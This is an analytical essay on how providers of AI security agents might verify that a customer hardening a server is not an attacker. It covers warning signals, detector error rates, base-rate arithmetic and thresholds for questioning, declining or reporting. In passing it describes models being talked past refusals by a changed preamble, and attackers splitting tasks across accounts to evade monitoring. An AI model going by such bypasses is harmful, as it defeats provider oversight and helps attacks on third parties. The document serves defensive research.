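# End-use verification for AI agents that provide security services

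## What end-use verification means for AI security work

End-use verification means checking, before or after supply, that a product's actual user and use match what the buyer declared. It comes from export control, where governments want to know whether a pump will end up in a chemical plant or in a missile. Computer security now has the same problem because AI systems do work that until recently took a skilled person. A security agent is an AI system that carries out security work on a customer's systems by taking a series of actions on its own. It does much the same work for a hospital as for a criminal who launches attacks from the server it is working on, and the company that provides the agent has no obvious way to tell the two customers apart.

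In an ordinary job, a customer rents a server from a hosting company and asks a security agent to install missing software updates, close unneeded network ports, put a protective proxy in front of the machine and set up recovery so that the service comes back after an outage. This is called hardening, which means making a computer system harder to break into or disrupt. The US standards institute NIST defines it more narrowly, as "patching vulnerabilities and turning off nonessential services". The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) quotes that definition but opts for a broader one that includes anything that lowers the risk.

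Suppose the customer is a clinic and the server holds its appointment system. The updates fix known flaws that a thief could use to reach patient records, and closing ports leaves fewer ways in. The proxy receives all incoming traffic, drops floods of junk requests and passes on the rest, so the clinic stays online under attack. If the server fails, recovery restores the appointments.

Now suppose the machine is a command-and-control server, from which an attacker sends instructions to compromised computers. The agent would type the same commands to secure it. The updates would keep out rival gangs and the police. Closing ports would leave less for researchers to detect when they scan the internet for such servers. The proxy would hide the server's address, so a victim who wants to complain to the hosting company may not be able to find out which company that is. The recovery measures would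 help the attacker get back online after a police seizure, as they would after any other outage.

Criminals do care about this sort of upkeep. LockBit, a gang that broke into companies and extorted them, lost its servers to an international police operation in February 2024 and announced within about a week that it had restored them, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. By the leader's account, quoted in TechSpot's *LockBit ransomware group bounces back*, the police got in because the gang had neglected to update PHP, the software behind its web pages, but backup sites on servers without PHP survived, which let the gang undo much of the damage. A ransomware negotiator warns in Dark Reading's *LockBit's Leak Site Reemerges, a Week After 'Complete Compromise'* that the leader has a reputation for tall tales, and the leader conceded that the police might have used some other flaw. Still, the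 two tasks in this account, patching and backups, make up half of the clinic's job list, and no AI was involved.

### How a security agent works

An agent that does security work needs deep access to the systems it protects. *SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source hardening system built from four cooperating AI agents. The system connects remotely to a Linux server and runs a scanner that compares the machine's settings with a US Defense Department checklist. The first agent sorts the findings and sets aside those that are unsafe to fix automatically, such as ones that require changes to disk partitions, which could leave the machine unable to start. A second agent drafts a fix for each remaining finding. Two more agents review the draft, one for its quality and its effect on security, the other for the risk that it will break something else on the system.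 If both approve, the second agent applies the fix with tools that run commands, read files and change files, and the scanner rechecks that finding. If a reviewer rejects the draft or the fix fails, the second agent gets the reasons in its next prompt and tries again, up to three times.

Hamara and colleagues tested six language models on virtual machines that started with about 25, 80 and 250 findings, and the best result was 73% of findings fixed. Every change passed two reviews, but neither reviewer's role, as they describe it, includes checking what the server is for. That omission is not an oversight in a compliance tool, but it means that end-use verification would have to be added to the usual design, and nothing in the work itself requires it.

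Their results also show a limit to what any supplier's check can achieve. One of the two strongest models tested was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI has released for anyone to download. The largest model did worse than one almost twenty times smaller on two of the three machines. The system can also run on local models, so a patient attacker could harden a server with no supplier watching. Verification can reach only the attackers who prefer to buy the service because it is better or less trouble.

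Commercial agents require comparable access. For the recovery step, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells an agent that investigates and resolves outages. It works with the customer's monitoring tools, code repositories and deployment pipelines, according to AWS documentation. Another AWS product runs penetration tests, which are agreed attempts to break into a system to find its weak points. According to AWS's *Enable penetration test*, the customer grants that agent a role in its own cloud account that lets the agent reach private networks, logs and stored passwords.

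Several companies may stand between the AI model and the person who ultimately benefits. The model developer makes and serves the model, while the security provider sells the service and often runs it on another company's model. *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes a platform from Anthropic, a model developer, on which other firms can build their own security agents, with audit logs and isolated credentials. It also describes a programme that supplies models to the consulting firms, security companies and equipment makers that operators of power grids and water systems already rely on. A water company served this way may have no contract with Anthropic. One firm can also be both developer and provider, as Anthropic is when it sells its own security product.

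A security provider's customer may have clients of its own, who are easy to overlook. Some hosting companies, known as bulletproof hosts, knowingly lease servers to criminals and ignore complaints about them. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from five other countries, warns that these hosts increasingly resell servers they have stolen or leased from legitimate companies, which may not know this is happening. Criminals use the servers to control hacked machines, deliver malware and run phishing sites. A reseller of this kind could hire a security agent and accurately describe itself as a small hosting business. The security provider would then have a real, paying customer but would not know who the end users were.

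The companies involved also know different things. A model developer may have a full record of the commands in a session without knowing whose server was involved, while the security provider has the customer's name and payment card details. Only the customer knows who its own clients are, and a dishonest customer cannot be relied on to identify them truthfully.

### Three questions that people run together

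Judging the server job requires asking whether the technique is dangerous, whether the customer has the right to authorize work on this system, and what the system is for. Discussions of AI and hacking tend to treat these as the single question of whether a request is safe.

Most published work concerns the danger of the technique. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, give the most careful version. They had experts rate requests on five scales: how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much skill it takes, how much the request would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such a thing. The experts ignored whatever purpose the user stated. There is a good reason for that. Three leading models refused a request to collect password files from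 cloud storage and wipe the logs, then complied with the same request under a different preamble. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 essay from the security firm where most of the same researchers work, had already pointed out how easily a user can write that the target is "my own system". (Models in use often go by something cruder than either content or purpose, namely attack-related words, as *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found.)

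The server job scores very well on these scales. Linder and colleagues put tightening an access policy in the lowest risk category and say that "there is no harm in tightening security". They add that the request in their example leaves the changes to the user, which lowers the risk further. A security agent makes the changes itself, and they suggest that a later version of the framework should separate advice from execution. They give their example of firewall configuration and hardening across a whole organisation the top grade for defensive benefit, "essential". But they define that benefit as the improvement in the defences of "the user or their organisation", so a ransomware gang's firewall counts for as much as a hospital's. The framework is a fair way to stop models from refusing honest defenders, which is what they set out to do. It cannot pick out the dishonest customer in the server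 example, because the technique that customer asks for is legitimate.

The word "dual-use" hides the same gap. It means having both legitimate and harmful uses, but writing on AI and security nearly always applies it to a defensive skill that someone turns to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the standard example of a model that finds software flaws quickly, which helps people exploit them as well as fix them. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) goes further and treats some defensive and offensive abilities as equivalent, so that progress in one is progress in the other. In the server job, the patch does what a patch should do and nobody turns it to attack, but the harm falls on people with no connection to the server.

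Authorisation is the question that security firms have the most practice with, because a penetration test without the owner's consent is a crime in most places. AWS will not let its agent test a website until the customer proves ownership of the domain by changing a record that only someone in control of it could change. This works well against an intruder who points the agent at a stranger's site. It does nothing against an attacker who registered the domain last week, because the attacker can change the record too. Such an attacker also owns the server or holds a valid lease on it, and can truthfully say that the agent has permission to work on it.

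The check has some use here because some attackers work from hijacked machines and may fail it. But it is meant to protect a system's owner from people who want to tamper with the system, and in the server example the owner is the one endangering people elsewhere.

Whether a technique is dangerous, whether its use is authorised, and what purpose the system serves are separate questions, and their answers can occur in almost any combination. A penetration tester who writes an exploit for a bank uses a dangerous technique with full authority and for a good purpose. An intruder who breaks into a stranger's server and then patches it to keep other intruders out is using a harmless technique without authority. The attacker who hardens a rented server uses a harmless technique with authority, but for a bad purpose. Developers' programmes for vetted security professionals mostly focus on technique.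 Anthropic's, for example, is for practitioners whose work overlaps with its dual-use categories, so a customer who only wants patches and a firewall has little reason to apply.

### What export control calls these things

Export control is the field with the longest practice in checking what a thing will be used for. Governments restrict the sale abroad of goods, software and technology that could serve a foreign army or a weapons programme, many of which also have peaceful buyers. "Dual use" has a narrower sense in US export rules than in computer security, and describes items with both commercial and military or proliferation applications. The definitions published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, mention a titanium-coated pump that was designed for a missile but could also handle other corrosive fluids. Inspecting the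 pump more closely would not show how a buyer will use it, so regulators examine the buyer and the planned use. Part 744 of the US rules consists of controls based on end user and end use, with lists of named foreign parties attached.

In those rules, the end user is the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, not a forwarding agent or other intermediary. End use is what that person will do with the item. A glossary from UA Little Rock, a university in Arkansas, calls for "a detailed description" of the intended use, not just a label such as "industrial". Diversion is the passing of a product or service to a user or use other than the one declared or allowed. An exporter "knows" of a circumstance if it is aware of a high probability that the circumstance exists, and regulators may infer that awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts. In the server job, the bulletproof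 host's criminal clients would be the end users, attacks would be the end use, and a security provider that deliberately avoided asking would not be excused for not knowing. The parallel is more in method than in law, because BIS defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology, and work on someone's server is none of these.

A security service leaves behind a changed system rather than a product, and this difference affects nearly every comparison between the two fields. An official can visit a factory a year after it buys a pump and see whether the pump is still there, and the maker can refuse to send spare parts. Once an agent has closed a server's ports, set up its backups and logged out, the provider has nothing to take back. The provider's logs may show what the server looked like that day, but not what it hosts a month later. The work also makes later inspection harder, because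 it was meant to keep outsiders out.

At the end of a run, SHIELDS turns its successful fixes into a script that can apply them to other machines, so a customer could declare one server and harden fifty with no agent present. But the Defense Department revises its checklists every quarter, and Hamara and colleagues note that each revision may undo earlier work. A customer who wants to stay current has to make the updates alone or return to the security provider, and each return gives the provider another chance to inspect the machine.

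## What an agent can see while it secures a system

Before inspecting a customer's machine, a security provider has to decide what would count as a warning sign. Possible warning signs can be found on the machine, on the wider internet, and in the records of the account that ordered the work. Most of them also appear in honest security work, because people who study attackers, imitate them or clean up after them have much the same software and files.

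The table lists the main signals. The model developer sees what is on the machine only if the agent passes it to the model, which usually includes the output of each command. If the agent never opens a folder, the developer learns nothing about its contents. In the table, incident response means the investigation and clean-up after a break-in, and a sinkhole is a server that defenders use to receive connections from infected machines, usually after taking over the attacker's domain.

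| Signal | Who can see it | Honest activity that looks the same | What removing it costs an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control software for remote machines | Agent, and the developer through it | Authorised attack simulation, IT support | Little: a modified copy or another server |
| Regular calls from unrelated computers | Agent, developer through it, network operators | Monitoring services, sinkholes | A lot, since the calls carry the orders; disguise is cheaper |
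| Stolen passwords or data | Agent, if it opens files | Incident response, malware laboratories | Little: encryption or storage elsewhere |
| Lists of targets | Agent, if it opens files | Penetration tests, sales lists | Little, by the same means |
| Domain history | Anyone who knows the domain | New businesses | Some money and patience |
| Threat-intelligence lists | Anyone who knows the address or domain | Hijacked sites, addresses with a bad previous tenant | Little: a new address |
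| Abuse reports | The hosting company, which may not share them | Hijacked sites, mistaken complaints | The trouble of changing hosts |
| Internet-wide scan results | Anyone who knows the address | Decoy servers, attack simulation | Little, since hardening does much of it |
| Identity and payment | Security provider | Resellers, customers who value privacy | A front company or a borrowed identity |
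| Linked accounts | Provider and developer, each for its own service | Agencies, shared offices | More accounts and some care |
| Requests across sessions | Developer, and the provider if it keeps logs | Penetration testers, security researchers | Splitting the work between accounts or suppliers |

### On the machine

Software that controls other people's computers can have legitimate uses, so finding it is often not conclusive evidence of wrongdoing. Cobalt Strike, the best-known example, is a commercial product for penetration tests and other authorised attack simulation, but criminals also use it. Recorded Future, in its *2025 Year in Review* (2026), judges that most of the simulation tools it tracks have had both legitimate and malicious users. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) lists 14,952 command-and-control servers in the first half of 2026. Simulation tools made up 38.6% of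 detections among the twenty most common kinds of software on them. Sliver, a free simulation tool, ranked first with 3,008 detections. NetSupport Manager, an ordinary product for remote IT support that attackers also use without permission, ranked twentieth.

An agent that finds Sliver running on a server has good reason to think that the server sends commands to other machines. But finding Sliver doesn't show whether the owners of those machines agreed to this. Evidence of their agreement is usually in a contract with a client who can confirm it, and a provider can ask for that evidence.

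An attacker's server may also hold very little. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes one such server in detail, using a month of logs from the AI tool that built it. The server ran a single small web program that wrote nothing to disk. The program kept a list in memory of the eight compromised computers, all in a dental clinic, with each one's name, address and time of last contact. Each computer checked for new orders every five seconds. An agent would have found the list at once by querying the running program, but not by searching the disk.

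Trend Micro points out that the attacker could have an AI rewrite the file names and web paths in moments. The regular calls are harder to do without, because compromised computers have to get their instructions somehow. That makes the calls the most durable sign on the machine, but they aren't easy to recognize. Trend Micro reports that each call looked much like a visit to an ordinary web page, and only the repetition distinguished them.

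Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Striking Back At Cobalt*, measured how much traffic patterns can reveal when the contents are encrypted. They ran Cobalt Strike with settings that imitated four different websites and trained models on features such as the size, direction and timing of messages. The models' average F1 scores ranged from 0.78 to 1. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that the method finds). A score of 1 means no false alarms and no missed cases.

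For these scores, Parssegny and colleagues assume a defender who watches a network with an infected computer in it and tries to pick out that computer's calls from everyone else's browsing. A security agent on the server sees the calls arrive instead, and there is no reason to expect the same scores there. The agent would have to tell an attacker's server from legitimate servers that also have many regular visitors, such as one that monitors a company's equipment or one that phone apps check for messages. A sinkhole is even harder to tell apart, because it receives the same calls that the attacker's server used to get.

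A proxy makes it harder for an agent to see which machines are connecting to a server. The dental clinic's computers reached the attacker through a tunnel run by Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites. On a server set up this way, a list of network connections typically shows the tunnel but not the machines behind it. To count those machines, the agent would have to read the web program's own records.

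Stolen passwords and lists of targets come closest to showing what a server is for, but the agent has to open files to find them. Even then, the files may be an incident responder's copy of stolen data or a list of systems that a client has asked a penetration tester to attack. An attacker who expects an inspection can move or encrypt such files beforehand, though not all do. The attacker in Trend Micro's logs had a standing instruction telling the AI to save any credentials it came across. A file search would therefore mostly catch careless attackers, and it would intrude on the privacy of every honest customer.

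### From outside the machine

Outside checks need only an address or a domain name, which the customer has to supply anyway. Most of the detection research that reports measurements is also about these checks.

Alam, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *BotScan*, find command-and-control servers by imitating the malware that contacts them. They run captured malware in a sealed test environment, record the messages it sends to its server, and send the same messages to other addresses on the internet. They count an address as a command-and-control server if its reply matches one recorded from real malware traffic. The approach worked for at least 72% of the 1,842 malware samples they collected, all written for internet-connected devices such as cameras.

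The accuracy test used 528 live command-and-control servers and 800 benign ones, which included file-transfer servers, DNS servers and decoys. Precision was 98.8% and recall 74.8%, so the method found about 395 of the command-and-control servers and wrongly flagged about five of the benign ones, a false-positive rate of roughly 0.6%.

A provider checking one new customer would get weaker results than these. The 528 servers were already known to be live. When Alam and colleagues probed known servers every two days for twenty days, the typical server answered only one probe in ten, so a single check on the day of the order would usually find nothing. The method also covers only six families of device malware, which leaves out tools such as Cobalt Strike, and it needs an open port that responds to unknown hosts. Once an agent has closed ports and restricted who may connect, there may be nothing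 left to probe, so the provider should run the check before the job.

A positive result can also implicate the wrong person. In one of their searches, Alam and colleagues found 382 live command-and-control servers, 198 of which belonged to Mozi and Hajime. In these peer-to-peer botnets, infected devices pass instructions to one another, and the paper counts any device that can admit new devices as a command-and-control server. The owner of such a device is very likely a victim, and refusing to secure it would leave it in the botnet.

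*MANTIS* (Deniz, Nabeel and colleagues, 2025) finds malicious domains by relying on attackers' habit of reusing the same hosting. Each day the system takes about 3,000 newly reported attack domains, looks up the IP addresses they have pointed to, and collects other domains that recently used those addresses. A model then classifies the collected domains using their names, hosting history and connections to one another. On data from 2022 and 2023, it had a precision of 99.7%, a recall of 86.9% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

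This method may produce more false positives among security customers. Deniz and colleagues leave out honest domains that attackers have hijacked and the domains of web-hosting services. When they included both, the false-positive rate rose from 0.5% (at a less strict setting than the one above) to 4.55%. A break-in is a common reason to hire security help, so a provider will probably have many hijacked domains among its honest customers.

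The precision figure also rests partly on an assumption. Deniz and colleagues followed 1,000 flagged domains for two months and found 12 false alarms, but their expert reviewed only domains that had a working web page and that the usual scanners had not already marked as malicious. They counted dead or empty sites as malicious, which is a fair guess because attackers do abandon domains quickly.

*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined 1.52 million domains that at least five scanners flagged between January and May 2026. The domains it attributes to attackers had a median age of 60 days when a scanner first saw them, and three in ten were at most a week old. I would be careful about treating a domain's youth as a strong signal, even though these figures make it look like one.

 

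Mashood and Nabeel put any flagged domain that was three or more years old into a separate group of hijacked sites, so the attackers' domains in their study were all less than three years old by definition. The study has no comparison group of honest domains, and a clinic that opened in the spring will also have a new domain. Mashood and Nabeel also report that 77.9% of the attackers' domains came in batches, but they count any five flagged domains registered through the same registrar on the same day as a batch. At a registrar that sells thousands of domains daily, unrelated buyers could easily make up a batch.

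The easiest check is to consult threat-intelligence lists, which an agent can do without help. *An LLM-Powered AI Agent Framework for Holistic IoT Traffic Interpretation* (2025) describes an agent that checks every public address it encounters against VirusTotal, which pools results from many scanners, and against the scan records of Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. But the lists miss a lot. Of the 896 live servers that Alam and colleagues found, 112 were absent from three widely used threat feeds. Of the 1,000 domains that Deniz and colleagues followed, at least five scanners flagged 47.7% at the start and 70.3% two months later.

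Blocklists also differ in what they cover. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared free blocklists against real traffic from June 2025, and the matches from two of them did not overlap at all. Paid services may not fill the gap. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) reports that Bouwman and colleagues, who had full access to two leading vendors, found an overlap of only 2.5% to 4.0% in the attackers the vendors tracked. A clean result from one list is therefore weak evidence about a customer, and clean results from several are only somewhat better.

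A match is more informative, but it may concern somebody else. Cloud companies reassign addresses between customers, and attackers rent from the same companies as everyone else. Spamhaus found more new command-and-control servers at DigitalOcean, a mainstream cloud company, than on any other network. The history of a whole block of addresses has the same weakness. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* traces a short burst of Cobalt Strike servers in December 2025 to addresses, some of which a seven-month-old organisation had acquired only three months earlier. Censys, an internet-scanning company, stresses that it is not accusing the organisation of bad intent, and a legitimate new hosting business would have the same short history.

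Scan results can also make a customer look more legitimate than it is. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer et al., 2026) reports a January 2026 scan of the internet for servers that store medical images. Filtering out decoys, faulty responders and other artefacts reduced the apparent number of exposed servers by 39%. Shodan listed the decoy satellite systems in *HoneySat* (2025) without labelling them as decoys. If researchers can convincingly imitate a hospital system, a criminal can too, so a scan that finds medical software is weak evidence that the customer is a clinic.

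Some companies see much more internet traffic than a security provider does. Lumen (2026), which runs part of the internet's backbone, reports that it monitors about 46,000 command-and-control servers a day, using records of traffic between addresses. Such records could show that a customer's server exchanges traffic with hundreds of infected machines, without anyone opening a file on the server. A provider would have to buy these records or be given access to them.

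### In the account

The security provider has the customer's name and payment details, but the model developer may know more about what else the account has done. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account using activity across Anthropic's chat product, coding tool and programming interface, the output of classifiers (programs that sort requests into allowed and suspect), and outside threat intelligence. Of the 832 accounts, 69% had used the model to develop attack tools and 55% to impair a target's defences.

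Neither activity is part of the server job. An attacker who asked only for patches and a proxy would show none of the techniques in the study. The useful signal is the connection between jobs. If an account writes malware on Monday that connects to an address, and on Tuesday asks an agent to harden the server at that address, the second request looks more suspicious than it would alone. A penetration-testing firm might do both, but it should be able to name its client.

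It is unknown how often this would work. Guru and colleagues selected accounts that Anthropic had already caught and had enough detail about, so their sample cannot be used to estimate how many attackers went unnoticed or how many honest accounts have a similar history. They did find that technical skill and the number of techniques used were weak predictors of an account's risk.

An attacker can also hide the connection between parts of an attack by opening many accounts and giving each one a harmless-looking piece of the task. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) proposes detecting this by comparing activity across accounts, which requires some way to tell which accounts belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) notes that strong identity checks help with this but reduce access and privacy. They would not help much if the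 attacker wrote the malware with one company's model and hired a security agent that runs on another's, because neither developer would see both halves unless they shared what they knew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some sharing with authorities and industry partners, but only about operations Anthropic had already found.

### The server job, step by step

The job in the opening example covers updates, ports, a proxy and recovery. Each task reveals something about the server's purpose, even if the agent isn't trying to find out.

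To install updates, the agent lists the software on the machine and restarts some of it. On the clinic's server, it would expect to find a database and an appointment program. On the attacker's server, it might find Sliver, or only a web server and a short script it doesn't recognise, as it might at many honest businesses.

The agent learns more about how a system is used when it closes ports. It has to find out which program is behind each open port and decide whether the customer needs it, which often requires knowing what the program is for. Asking the customer what connects to a service, and why, is an ordinary part of this work. The customer's answer is also a declaration of end use, which the agent can compare with the connections it sees.

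To set up the proxy, the agent needs the domain name and a description of normal traffic, so that the filter lets real visitors through. The filter can also block malware's traffic. In Trend Micro's logs, Cloudflare's filter blocked the compromised computers' requests until the AI changed how they identified themselves. If an agent has to make an exception for eight computers calling every five seconds, it learns about those calls through its work. To set up recovery, the agent also needs the names and sizes of the folders and databases that the customer wants back after a failure, but usually not their contents.

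To see anything else in the catalogue, the agent would have to do a search that the job does not require, by opening files, reading database records, inspecting the memory of running programs or looking up the callers one by one. The access it has for the job would often allow this, so the limit is what the customer has agreed to.

The clinic's database holds patients' names and appointments. A gang that had robbed a clinic would have a copy of the same records with the same column headings, so an agent that opened the database could read a good deal of private information and still not know whether it was the clinic's own or a stolen copy. Whatever the agent read would also go to the model developer, a company that the patients have probably never dealt with. Even looking up the IP addresses of people who visited the clinic's website discloses those addresses to a third party.

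Yaben and colleagues show that an investigator can learn a lot without opening patient records. They only opened connections and sent a standard test message. Unlike an earlier study, they retrieved no images or patient details. They could still identify software versions and find 3,979 servers that accepted connections without encryption or a login. Buying scan data does not entirely avoid the privacy problem. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (2024) reports that Shodan tried to reach the settings and live pictures of internet cameras, and that Censys collected email addresses and telephone numbers from exposed company directories.

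The contract also affects what an agent may look at. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a customer may do so only on the customer's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. An instruction to patch a server is hard to read as permission to search its patient records for signs of crime. A provider that wants to search would need to say so in its terms, which would drive away some honest customers and warn the dishonest ones. Customers would much more readily accept terms that cover only what the job reveals and outside lookups of their own address and domain. Those terms would also let the provider ask questions or stop work without first proving anything.

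### What detection research has not tested

None of the outside detectors was tested from the position of a security agent, which has administrator access and a customer who can prepare the machine before the agent arrives. The nearest evidence comes from *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents that investigate break-ins. *LEGION* simulated two companies with hundreds of thousands of logged events and hid attacks among them, using 74 scenarios. It also added innocent events that resemble attacks, such as an employee logging in from abroad on an unfamiliar device. Each agent received one short alert and had to work out what had happened.

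Across five agent designs, recall was between 0.82 and 0.88 and precision between 0.61 and 0.72. The agents found most of the addresses, domains and other traces that belonged to the attack, but roughly three or four in ten of the items they reported did not belong to it. The number of harmless look-alikes does not seem to be the main reason. When Amouyal and colleagues tripled that number for one design, its precision fell only from 0.69 to 0.67.

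An agent that makes this many mistakes about individual traces should not accuse customers on its own authority. But the test differs from the server job in ways that could raise or lower the error rate. Every scenario contained an attack, so the results do not show how often an agent would flag a clean system. The company was always the victim, and its logs were there to help the investigator, whereas in the server job the suspect owns the machine, decides what the agent may see and can delete the logs before the agent connects.

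The mix of cases also differs. About 40% of the machines in BotScan's accuracy test were command-and-control servers, and the 98.8% precision depends on that share. Attackers would presumably be far rarer among an ordinary security provider's customers.

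## How often a warning sign would be right

If attackers are rare among a security provider's customers, even a fairly accurate check will flag mostly honest customers. A check that wrongly flags 1% of honest customers will flag 1,000 out of 100,000, and there may be fewer than 1,000 attackers to find. The share of customers who are attackers is called the base rate, and ignoring it when judging what a flag means is the base-rate fallacy.

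In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked out what this means for programs that watch computers for break-ins. The example is a small site whose machines write a million log records a day and which has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Attacks therefore account for 2 in every 100,000 records. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would have to limit false alarms to about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be right.

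The share of intrusions caught matters much less. At the stricter setting, a detector that caught only 70% of them would still be right in 58% of its alarms. Axelsson took research on power stations and paper mills to suggest that most operators would lose all faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still lacked a clear idea of what a low false-alarm rate is. Published tests make the problem easy to miss because researchers include so many attacks in them. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that have been turned against their users. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. One detector they trained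 did fairly well on the usual measure, but only 7.6% of its alarms would be right if 2% of sessions were attacks, and 0.4% if 0.1% were.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, which here means the number of attackers per honest customer:

> odds after a flag = p / (1 − p) × d / f

Here p is the base rate, so p / (1 − p) is the odds before the check. The check flags a share d of attackers and a share f of honest customers. The likelihood ratio, d / f, measures the strength of the evidence. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o / (1 + o).

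In an invented example, a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are attackers. A check catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so it flags 90 attackers and 999 honest customers. It flags attackers at 90 times the rate of honest customers (a likelihood ratio of 90), so a flag is strong evidence, but only about 8% of flags are right.

Now the provider runs a second, independent check on the flagged customers. It catches 80% of the attackers among them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest customers. That leaves 72 attackers and about 50 honest customers, so 59% of the customers flagged by both checks are attackers. However, requiring both flags misses 28 attackers, up from 10 with the first check alone.

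The invented error rates are not especially pessimistic. With BotScan's measured error rates, about 11% of flags would be right at this base rate. The detector in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) caught 93.1% of harmful passages when allowed to flag up to 5% of harmless sessions.

The value of f also depends on who the honest customers are. Abbasi and colleagues included some harmless sessions that were meant to look suspicious. If 2% of sessions were attacks, their detector's alarms would be right 11.7% of the time when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but 3.9% of the time when all of them were suspicious-looking. A provider whose customers include many penetration testers and recently hacked businesses should expect a figure closer to 3.9%.

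Repeating a check also raises f. If a provider checks each of a customer's 100 sessions and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it will flag 63% of honest customers at least once. The provider therefore has to convert the error rate per session into one per customer before using it to decide whom to refuse.

### When one false identity passes both checks

The 59% figure requires the two checks to be independent. Among attackers, and separately among honest customers, the result of one check must not help predict the result of the other. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) lists this among the conditions for multiplying odds. When two sources partly repeat the same evidence, multiplying counts some of it twice.

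Suppose the first check looks up the customer's company in a business register and the second confirms the company's address and bank details. An attacker who has taken over a real company's identity may be able to use it to pass both checks. In the example, the first check misses ten attackers. An independent second check that catches 80% of attackers would catch eight of the ten, leaving two who pass both. But if all ten have identities good enough to pass either check, the second catches none of them. It may still catch 80% of all attackers, but only ones the first check has already caught.

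About 94,000 honest customers pass both checks. The chance that a customer who passes both is an attacker is about 1 in 9,400, but a provider that assumed the checks were independent would put it at 1 in 47,000. The second check makes the provider more confident without catching any more attackers, and running it on every customer also wrongly flags about 5,000 honest ones.

False alarms can overlap too. Both checks might flag an honest new company that pays with a foreign card. If the second check flagged all 999 honest customers that the first had flagged, only about 7% of double flags would be right.

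*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) notes that classifiers which treat related signals as independent usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, but tend to rank cases in the right order. A provider could therefore use such a score to decide which customers to look at first, but should not read it as the chance that a customer is an attacker. A better second check would use evidence that the false identity does not affect, such as the traffic reaching the server. Recording which facts each check relied on also helps a reviewer see when two clean results depend on the same company registration.

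### How sure a provider needs to be

Refusing every flagged customer would turn away hundreds of honest ones, and ignoring the flags would make the checks pointless. Doctors face a similar choice when they have to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe the standard model, which Pauker and Kassirer developed. Let B be the benefit of acting if the suspicion is right and H the harm of acting if it is wrong. If p now stands for the probability that this particular customer is an attacker, acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as:

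> p > H / (H + B)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly refusing a customer does a tenth as much harm as serving an attacker, the threshold falls to about 9%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same formula to alerts in corporate security centres. Acting can be reasonable even when the customer is probably honest. Elkan gives the example of a bank blocking a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

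A security provider can respond in several ways, so it should compare each response with the next milder one. In the table, H is the extra harm to an honest customer from taking the stronger step, and B is the extra benefit if the customer is an attacker. The ratios are invented.

| Response | H : B | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | 1 : 199 | 0.5% |
| Pause for human review | 1 : 19 | 5% |
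| Decline the work | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Report to the authorities | 19 : 1 | 95% |

With these ratios, an average customer in the worked example, who has a 0.1% chance of being an attacker, should get no extra attention. One flag raises the chance to 8%, which is enough to pause and ask a question. Two independent flags raise it to 59%, which is enough to decline the work. Neither probability is close to high enough to justify a report.

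The threshold for reporting a customer is high because the provider has already withdrawn its help by declining. A report adds only what the authorities can do with it, and it could put an honest customer under investigation. If the evidence pointed to an attack in progress on a hospital, the benefit of reporting, B, would be much larger and the threshold would be lower.

A question takes an honest customer a few minutes to answer, and the answer is further evidence. Suppose that 90% of honest customers can give a satisfactory answer, such as the name of a client who confirms the work, and that 30% of attackers can. After one flag, a poor answer raises the probability that the customer is an attacker from 8% to 39%, and a good one lowers it to about 3%. So a weak signal can justify a question even though the customer is very probably honest, but not a report, which the provider cannot take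 back if a good explanation turns up the next day.

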